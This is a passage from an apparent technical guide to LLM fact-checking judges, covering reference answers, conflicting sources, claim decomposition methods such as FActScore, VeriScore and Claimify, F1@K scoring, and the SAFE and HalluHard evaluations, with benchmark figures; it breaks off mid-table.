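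References instead helped the judge on questions with one correct answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the same judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.852 with the source text alone, about 0.90 with both the source text and the reference answer, and 0.919 with the reference alone. A developer can therefore give the judge a reference for a question such as "When did the Titanic set sail?", but should leave it out when many answers would be acceptable.

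### Wrong documents and short excerpts

Giving a judge the wrong document can do more harm than giving it none. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* replaced the true source with one from another question, similar in type and length. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 with no document to 20.9 with the wrong one, and fell to 7.5 with the true source. These counts are high partly because the study pooled every complaint from three runs. The judge also caught more errors with the wrong document than with none, 76% compared with 61%, because it flagged more text and some of it happened to be wrong. With the true source, it caught 92%.

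Irrelevant documents lowered the catch rate less when the right document was also present, with 2 to 10 of them lowering it by 2 to 5 points.

The judge also caught almost as many errors when it saw only excerpts from the source. For each claim, the researchers selected the three most similar sentences, which together made up 11% of the text. The judge caught 90.8% of the errors with these excerpts, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. A developer could use excerpts for a first check and show the judge the full source before it confirms an error, since support for the claim may be elsewhere in the document.

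Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, with almost no loss in the catch rate. Asking the judge to restate a long source before grading did not help, and on summaries it lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665.

### Revising an answer on the judge's advice

Many systems send the judge's criticisms back to the model and ask for a revised answer. Hosho tested this on instructions with checkable requirements such as length and format (IFEval), factual questions (HaluEval QA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Automatic checks, not the judge, scored the revised answers.

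| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |

On IFEval, advice from a judge that hadn't seen the material led the model to break 331 requirements it had already met and fix only 90. On a subset of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds of advice.

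The IFEval test was unusually harsh because the judge could not see the instruction at all. When the judge saw the user's request without the specific requirements, as if those were in a hidden system prompt, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. HaluEval QA is closer to ordinary use, since the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source text. The judge's advice lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but telling the model to revise without advice lowered it by 3, so the advice may have done little harm.

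How much it helped to give the judge the source also depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Gemini, advice based on the source raised accuracy on HaluEval QA by about 16 points, while advice without the source lowered it by about 7 points.

Before running most of the experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 predictions, each with a threshold for success. They tested 81, of which 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The broad predictions mostly held, including that showing the judge the source helps and that showing it a reference summary hurts. Many of the failures were predictions of exact effects based on the researchers' theory. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written, and many of the tests used a single judge model. The direction of the main effects is therefore more reliable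 than their size.

### Fixed collections and approved websites

A fixed knowledge base helps only if it contains the right document and the search finds it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checking systems on several collections. For claims by scientific experts, one system's top five results included 73% of the relevant abstracts in a collection of 5,183. For social media posts about the climate, its top five included only 10% of the relevant abstracts in a collection of 394,269. The second task was harder because the collection was larger and the posts used informal language.

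Replacing the search results with evidence selected by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models. On the climate posts, two Llama 3.1 models were less accurate with search results than with the claim alone. Simple classifiers that saw only the claim did better than the language models on these posts, which suggests that the label can often be predicted from the claim's wording. The size of the drop in accuracy may therefore be specific to this dataset.

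An approved list keeps out many unreliable pages, but it has the same coverage problem. If none of the approved sites mentions a claim, the correct verdict is "not enough information", not "refuted". A developer also has to decide which publishers to trust, whereas on the open web the judge has to decide this itself. For this reason, the tests in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) range from a claim with no evidence to one with up to ten candidate pages.

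### Curated fact-checks and leaked verdicts

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from curated evidence. The study tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had already checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or answer "not enough information".

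Each model judged the claims both from memory and with six summaries from a database of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. Some models also judged them with web search. The table gives macro F1, which averages how accurately a model uses each of the six ratings. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With curated summaries | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
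| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

Reasoning helped much less than evidence. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3 from memory, and o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, but Gemini's reasoning version scored 0.03 lower than the standard one. Web search greatly improved the two OpenAI models and slightly hurt Gemini, which almost never cited a web page. Curated summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, which looks large partly because the scores from memory were low.

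Each curated summary also ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search put the summary for the claim being tested among the top six results 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding that summary and copying its verdict, with little reasoning about the evidence. This means the experiment can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models mainly lack access to the right information, rather than the ability to reason about it. Deleting the verdicts might not fix the test, because the summaries also focused on each article's main conclusion.

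Web search also exposed the model to published verdicts. GPT-4o with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses, so at least some of its improvement probably came from finding the verdict there.

Whether leaked verdicts matter depends on the judge's job. False political claims often circulate again after fact-checkers have examined them, so a judge that recognises an old claim and finds the published verdict is useful. But a high score on such claims doesn't show that the judge can assess a new one. To test that, a developer has to remove the leaked verdicts from the evidence.

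To keep existing verdicts out of the evidence, *RW-Post* (2026) excludes major fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the original fact-check. Removing only the original article isn't enough because, as *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) explains, other organisations may have checked the same claim or repeated the verdict. An earlier study, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the false or misleading claims in a large dataset from 26 fact-checking organisations. Some of the leaks were on websites that don't belong to fact-checkers, including Pinterest.

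The models also often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing, which happened for about 3% of claims. DeVerna and colleagues had told them to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant.

Reliable sources can still be politically unbalanced. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, Stanford's summary of the study, the rating service NewsGuard considered nearly 99% of the cited sources generally credible, but the citations leaned left overall, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The study does not establish whether the lean comes from the models, the search engines or the supply of reliable sources. Anyone who approves sites for political claims should check for political lean as well as reliability.

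### When sources conflict or change over time

Good sources can disagree, and the right verdict depends on why they disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected search results for 458 questions, had experts label the type of conflict, if any, and set out how a model should answer in each case. The last column of the table adapts their rules for a judge.

| Reason for the disagreement | Example | What the judge should do |
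| --- | --- | --- |
| The answers are compatible but cover different cases | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Pass a claim that names the right conditions, and flag one that generalises too far |
| Experts or studies disagree | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Pass a claim that reports the disagreement, and flag one that treats the matter as settled |
| Some sources are out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Use the latest reliable source for the date in question |
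| A source is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Check the facts elsewhere and disregard the faulty source |

In the *Prison Break* example, one page gave 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode, although the season had started on 4 April. Only 5 of the 458 questions involved such errors, compared with 62 that involved outdated information and 115 that involved conflicting opinions or research. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common conflicts are in ordinary searches.

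For facts that change, the judge needs the date of the answer and the dates of its sources. Search results for the question about same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38 countries, and each figure may have been right when its page appeared. A developer also has to decide whether the judge should check that the answer was true when the model wrote it or that it is true now. Judging the answer by when it was written is fairer when comparing models, but whether it is true now matters more to someone about to rely on it.

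Some conflicts between sources disappear when the judge reads more of the page. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car. Judges that read only search snippets, such as those Badshah and colleagues tested with their SAGE procedure, can miss this context.

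Models often fail to recognise the type of conflict. The best model that Cattan and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified it correctly for 65.3% of questions. With an ordinary prompt, models answered appropriately 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them the correct type raised this by 24 points on average, and having them predict the type first raised it by 9. The prediction step helped most with conflicting opinions, where one model improved from 36% to 73%.

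Models may also overlook a conflict. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, gave eight models passages that disagreed about health and climate questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models reported between 38% and 68% of the conflicts. An explicit instruction to look for conflicts raised these figures by 8 to 28 points, but made answers slightly worse when the sources agreed. In the faulty answers the researchers examined, the most common mistake was to choose one side and leave out the other. Some models also invented an explanation to reconcile the sources.

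A judge is less likely to miss a conflict if it checks each source separately. FActScore and similar systems may count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even when another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare every claim with every document and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. They then calculate two scores for the answer. The first is the share of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document. The second is the average over all claims of

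contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the ratio for that claim is 0.25. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so an answer that fairly describes both sides can avoid a high score.

On 2,293 test cases, this method with Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the cases that had none. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and traced 28 to faulty labels in the test data, so the method's true accuracy may be higher. Long answers require many comparisons. With 30 claims and ten documents, the judge has to make 300.

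A judge should trace a disputed claim to its original source where it can, rather than count the documents on each side, because several documents may repeat the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts among the documents and asked them to answer again, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers and changed 2% to 4% of their correct answers to wrong ones. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after noting that several seemingly authoritative pages said chewing gum was illegal. The original source for that question is Singapore's regulations.

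## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A judge can only check a definite statement against evidence, and most answers contain many statements. Even a single sentence often contains too many to grade at once. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues found that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Claim-by-claim grading therefore starts by splitting the answer into claims, and mistakes in this step can change the verdicts.

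### From an answer to a list of claims

Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, works through an answer sentence by sentence. Suppose the answer is:

*Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her time, and she won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. She shared the first with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, so anyone who loves physics should read about her.*

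1. **Select.** The model keeps what evidence could confirm or refute. It drops the opinion that Curie was the most inspiring scientist and the advice to read about her.
2. **Resolve ambiguity.** "She" becomes Marie Curie and "the first" becomes her 1903 Nobel Prize.
3. **Split.** The model separates the facts that could be true or false independently.
4. **Restore context.** Each claim gets the names, dates and qualifiers it needs to make sense alone. Claimify does this in the same step as the splitting, and puts anything it inferred from the context in brackets.

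The result is four claims:

- Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903.
- Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911.
- Marie Curie shared her 1903 Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie.
- Marie Curie shared her 1903 Nobel Prize with Henri Becquerel.

Some sentences can be read in more than one way. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't make clear which is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking a claim the answer never made, but it also misses any errors in the discarded sentence. A developer should therefore report how many sentences the judge skipped.

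### Splits that change the verdict

Without its date, the last claim about Curie would read "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize with Henri Becquerel". A search might then return pages about the 1911 prize, which she won alone, and the judge might reject a true statement.

Metropolitansky and Larson give a similar example. A sentence describes a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulations. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", looks complete, but a search could find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare. To test whether a claim has enough context, they write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and check whether the verdicts differ. By this test, 78% to 81% of the claims from four extraction methods had enough context.

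Checking claims one at a time can also miss a false link between true facts. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee show a generated biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore, although it describes a man who never existed. To correct this, Chiang and Lee group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and check each group against a single person's page. On biographies from two open models, human annotators using this method gave scores 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. The researchers chose names shared by several people, so the error is probably rarer elsewhere.

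Changing the order of events can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in 1,303 story summaries so that the new order implied false causes. They measured how often a judge scored the faithful summary above a rearranged one, where 50% is chance. FActScore with GPT-4o-mini reached 50.5%, while the same model grading the whole text reached 64.2%. Checking the order of events as well as the facts improved on the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points. A judge that splits answers should also read the whole answer once to look for mixed-up people, events in the wrong order and unsupported causes.

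### From FActScore to VeriScore and later methods

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports, averaged over the answers. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators checked the claims, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Biographies suited the method because they consist mostly of specific, objective facts. In defining the score, Min and colleagues assumed that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

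These assumptions fail on more varied answers. FActScore extracts opinions and examples as if they were facts, and it may not replace a pronoun with the name it refers to. SAFE added a step to fix vague references but kept most of FActScore's splitting prompt. It could turn one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Such overlap can make a single fact or mistake count several times in an answer's score.

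Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. VeriScore extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from creative stories and 2.31 from text continuing recent non-fiction books, which suggests that it usually extracts nothing when there is nothing to check.

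Metropolitansky and Larson later found that VeriScore also leaves out many facts. They ran several methods with GPT-4o on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which annotators had already marked the sentences that contained factual claims.

| Method | Factual sentences that yielded a claim | Non-factual sentences left alone | Checkable details captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% |
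| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% |

VeriScore seldom extracts anything uncheckable, but in this comparison it missed almost half of the checkable details. A judge can't catch an error in a claim it never receives, however good the evidence is, so these omissions limit its catch rate. Claimify's designers ran the comparison, which favours their own method and covers only one set of answers, but the gap is large.

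There is also no natural point to stop splitting. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could remain one claim or become three. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues split the same biographies with several methods and got an average of 20 to 42 valid claims per biography, depending on the method. The biographies' FActScores also changed with the method, even though the text was identical. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if their answers were split with the same method.

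Careful extraction can keep the errors small. *VetScore* (2026) grades long answers to veterinary questions. Researchers inspected 120 of its splits and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting the faulty splits changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006.

### Grading claim by claim or grading the whole answer

Asking a judge to list claims can make it overlook what an answer leaves out. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge was given a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, and labelled that answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported" in a single call. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partially supported.

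Zhang compared four prompts. The first had the judge split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference. The second had it grade the whole answer using a list of criteria that included completeness. The third had it split the reference and check whether the answer covered each part, and the fourth had it split both. Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets. Each question had two answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. The other was a common misconception in TruthfulQA, while in ASQA and QAMPARI it contained about half of the correct content. The table gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6.

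| What the judge split | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | ASQA (incomplete explanations) | QAMPARI (incomplete lists) | Tokens per ASQA verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer | 97.5% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 570 |
| Nothing | 97.0% | 85.0% | 99.3% | 493 |
| The reference | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 631 |
| Both | 98.0% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 852 |

On ASQA, all four judges tested were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they graded the whole answer than when they split it into claims, and they used fewer tokens. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. Every claim in an incomplete answer may be correct, so checking those claims does not reveal what is missing.

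Splitting the answer beat whole-answer grading on the misconceptions by 0.5 to 3.3 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only two judges. The ranking also depended on how strictly the labels treated omissions. Zhang relabelled 60 answers and accepted nine of the incomplete ones as adequate. With these labels, splitting the answer led whole-answer grading by one or two answers for each of three judges, and splitting the reference came last. On answers that models wrote themselves, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, although some of those may have been incomplete.

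Developers should therefore split the answer to catch false statements and the reference to catch omissions. The experiment doesn't show whether to search separately for each claim, because the judge had a short reference and made only one call.

### When splitting helps and when it adds cost

Splitting an answer is most useful when each claim can have its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* by having the model Qwen3-14B check complex rumours from Twitter. When the model was given each rumour whole with all the evidence, its macro F1 was 0.56. When they split each rumour, gave the model the correct verdict on each part and repeated all the evidence after every part, it reached 0.59, which was not a clear improvement. When they instead matched each part with its own passages, it reached 0.63.

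The gain is modest, given that the model had been told which parts were true. Without those verdicts, it scored only 0.55 with matched evidence, slightly worse than without splitting. When models supplied the verdicts, matched evidence also limited the damage from their mistakes. Using its own verdicts, Qwen scored 0.60 with matched evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence. On a larger fact-checking dataset, splitting the claims without matching the evidence lowered macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

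Short claims often need no further splitting. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting them into two to four parts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but made checking two to four times as expensive. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims made verification worse, because some sub-questions led the model away from the central fact. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that, when compound claims were left whole, accepted them even though the evidence covered only part of the claim.

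Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems with *ElementCheck*, which splits only complex sentences. A model first lists the pairs of entities that a sentence connects, such as a scientist and a discovery. The system treats the sentence as complex if these pairs form a long chain or fall into separate groups. It checks a simple sentence as a whole. For a complex one, it checks each connection alongside the full sentence, then rewrites any unresolved parts as new claims and searches again.

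The researchers compared three systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 2,468 sentences for which all three had given a verdict. Balanced accuracy with three verdicts is the average of the accuracies for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", so random guessing would score about 0.33.

| System | Supported or not | Three verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FastFact | 0.651 | 0.480 |
| VeriScore | 0.744 | 0.518 |
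| ElementCheck | 0.738 | 0.571 |

ElementCheck was better than VeriScore at distinguishing refuted sentences from those without enough evidence, but no better at finding unsupported sentences. It needed 26 model calls per answer, compared with VeriScore's 45.

Much of its accuracy came from the second search. In a version that ignored complexity, searching again raised the catch rate from 16% to 52% and the false alarm rate from about 5% to 11%. The second search helped mainly with complex sentences, and sorting sentences by complexity cut the share that needed a second search from 59% to 21% with no loss of balanced accuracy. But the exact sorting rule may matter little, because in a separate test without the second search, it scored less than one point higher than choosing the same number of sentences at random.

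### Turning the verdicts into a score

The simplest score is precision, the share of the extracted claims that the evidence supports. (Precision here describes the answer, whereas a judge's precision is the share of its flags that are right.) A model can raise its precision by saying very little. VeriScore therefore also uses recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target, K. It combines the two in a measure called F1@K, which SAFE introduced:

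precision = supported claims / all extracted claims

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If no claims are supported, F1@K is 0. Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is about 0.70. The table shows how these values change when the answer gets shorter or longer.

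| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Cut to five safe claims | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| With 24 more unsupported claims | 40 | 34 | 0.54 | 0.625 | 0.58 |
| With 24 true but irrelevant claims | 64 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

F1@K penalises short answers but rewards padding them with irrelevant claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an audit of six versions of a model. The version with the shortest answers had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374, but a recall of only 0.019. About two fifths of the answers from the versions that wrote long ones contained true claims that didn't address the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on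 general questions. The true drops are probably smaller, because the filter also removed some relevant claims.

The score also depends on K. With K at 32 instead of 64, the original answer in the table would score 0.89. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers in a subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Under either rule, adding a model that makes many claims can lower every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that F1@K for identical answers shifted by more than 0.1 when the group of models changed. A developer should fix K before comparing models and report precision and the number of claims alongside F1@K.

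VeriScore counts both refuted claims and claims without enough evidence as unsupported, so an answer can score low without being false. Of 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked against search results, 55% were supported and only 3% were contradicted. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, among claims on which two human annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were right but only 65% of its rejections were. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. Small differences between models' scores may also be noise, because when VeriScore was run twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

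## Searching for evidence and reaching a verdict

Once it has a list of claims, a verifying judge looks for evidence on each one. It must choose what to search for, which results to open, how much to read and when to stop. The verdict is usually easy when a reliable page plainly confirms or contradicts the claim, and much harder when the search finds nothing. A system that marks such unresolved claims false can report several times as many errors as one that leaves them undecided.

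### One claim from query to verdict

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two judges disagreed on a physics claim that certain leptoquarks can contribute to the rare decay of a particle called a B_s meson into two muons. Leptoquarks are hypothetical particles that would interact with both quarks and leptons, the family that includes muons. The answer containing the claim cited a 2016 review article on leptoquarks.

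1. Write a query. It should name both the review and the decay, because a search for leptoquarks alone would return many other papers.
2. Run the search and look through the snippets, which are extracts of one or two sentences.
3. Choose which pages to open. Here the obvious choice is the cited review.
4. Read the relevant part. If the document is long, the judge can split it into blocks and keep the ones most similar to the claim.
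5. Decide whether the evidence is enough. If it isn't, write a new query aimed at what is missing, and search again.
6. Give a verdict, along with the passage that justifies it.

SAFE reads only snippets. These described a general review of leptoquark physics and did not mention the decay, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported. Fan and colleagues' judge opened the review, found a discussion of the decay, and marked the claim as supported, as the human annotators had.

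A snippet can also make a false claim look true. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, an answer cited the real SimpleQA paper and said that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The questions do cover diverse topics, but SimpleQA required answers that do not change over time. A judge that had read only a short description of the paper could easily miss this.

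Systems differ most in how they search for evidence. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query, while SAFE has a model write a new query after each search. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) has a model write two queries for each claim, because a single query may return one-sided evidence. Fang and Mackenzie did not test how much the second query helps.

### SAFE and its agreement with human raters

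SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is the usual starting point for later systems. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, checks whether the claim is relevant to the question, and then searches Google five times by default. A model reads the search snippets and decides whether they support the claim. Checking one claim can take eight model calls and five searches.

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that, in the original test, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters. According to DailyAI, SAFE used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now a very old model.

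DeepMind's researchers described this performance as superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected that beating underpaid crowd workers is different from beating professional fact-checkers. The figures support his objection. If SAFE and the raters were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the raters on only about 79%. If the raters were wrong that often, SAFE's 72% agreement with them is a poor measure of its accuracy.

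In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested SAFE with better labels. Three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies, and their majority vote was the gold label. The researchers also tested FActScore and their own method, BAFE, which compares each fact with a whole Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the fact.

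| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore often failed because it checked only one page. The Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page on the film does. SAFE's extra searches often returned the same results, and its snippets sometimes misled the model. BAFE starts with Wikipedia, which suits biographies, so its lead over SAFE may be smaller on other subjects.

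A judge can also have high agreement and still miss errors, since most claims in ordinary answers are true. ElementCheck (Wang et al.) reports that SAFE, run with GPT-4o-mini, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.535 over three benchmarks, which is close to chance.

### HalluHard and a judge that reads whole documents

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 to test models on questions that require obscure or detailed knowledge. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model generates the user's two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The prompt requires the tested model to cite a source for every factual statement.

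The judge runs on GPT-5-mini with reasoning. For each claim, it searches for up to five rounds and gets five results per round. In each round, it can open as many as two web pages and usually one PDF, and it keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. After every round, the model decides whether it has enough evidence. If it still can't reach a verdict, a model with its own browsing tools takes over.

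The judge then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so GPT-5-mini with web search checks each answer as a whole for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling roughly 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. To test their judge, Fan and colleagues compared these labels with its verdicts and with those of SAFE and an OpenAI model that searches the web for itself.

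| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human and human | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge and humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI search agent and humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge agreed with the humans most often on whether the source supports the claim, but the test is too small to rank the judges reliably. The paper gives no counts, but the percentages fit 87 matching verdicts out of 99 claims for the HalluHard judge, 84 for OpenAI's agent and 81 for SAFE. The 95% confidence intervals for the HalluHard judge (about 80% to 93%) and SAFE (about 73% to 88%) overlap.

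All the judges graded the same claims, so it is fairer to compare two judges only on the claims that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the HalluHard judge was right on six claims that SAFE got wrong, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good judges would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If the split was seven to one, the chance is 7%, and if it was ten to four, 18%. For the three-claim lead over OpenAI's agent, the chance is at least 25%.

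The evidence is weaker still because the claims come from only ten answers on one kind of question, so errors may cluster. The researchers also seem to have scored the judges only on claims where the two humans agreed, which would leave out the most debatable ones. If the HalluHard judge was right and SAFE wrong on 10% of claims, and the reverse was true on 4%, a test would need about 300 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

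In half of the cases where the HalluHard judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong, the cause was missing context in the snippets. Most of the other disagreements were about strictness. For example, one answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that teachers should guide struggling students with questions, and it added sample questions for a physics class. The HalluHard judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those questions. OpenAI's agent accepted them as illustrations, and the humans agreed. A clearer instruction about paraphrase might have changed the HalluHard judge's verdict, but reading more of the book would not have.

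In a separate check on 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge's verdict on the source 94% of the time and with its verdict on support 86% of the time. The annotator reviewed verdicts the judge had already given, which tends to raise agreement.

The HalluHard judge took about as long as OpenAI's agent and cost about a third as much. Searches for the ten answers cost about $0.11 in total, and the rest was spent on GPT-5-mini.

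Even the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. It mainly reduced errors in the references. The table gives the failure rates on research questions.

| Model | Source wrong or not found | Claim not supported by the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
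| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

These rates count a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source supports only part of it or if the citation has the wrong page numbers, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the model's statements were false. The average also combines the share of faulty claims in three subjects with the share of faulty answers in programming. Search did not help in every subject. With it, Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

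### Snippets or full pages

The leptoquark example suggests that a judge should always read the full page. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this, noting that a snippet has only 20 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words), which often leaves a judge undecided even though the answer is online.

But full pages also contain a lot of irrelevant text, which a weaker model may handle poorly. In the ElementCheck experiments, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten snippets, twenty snippets or passages from five full pages. They tested each version with a single search, then with a second, more specific search added for anything still unresolved.

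| Evidence | Catch rate, one search | Balanced accuracy, one search | Catch rate, second search | Balanced accuracy, second search |
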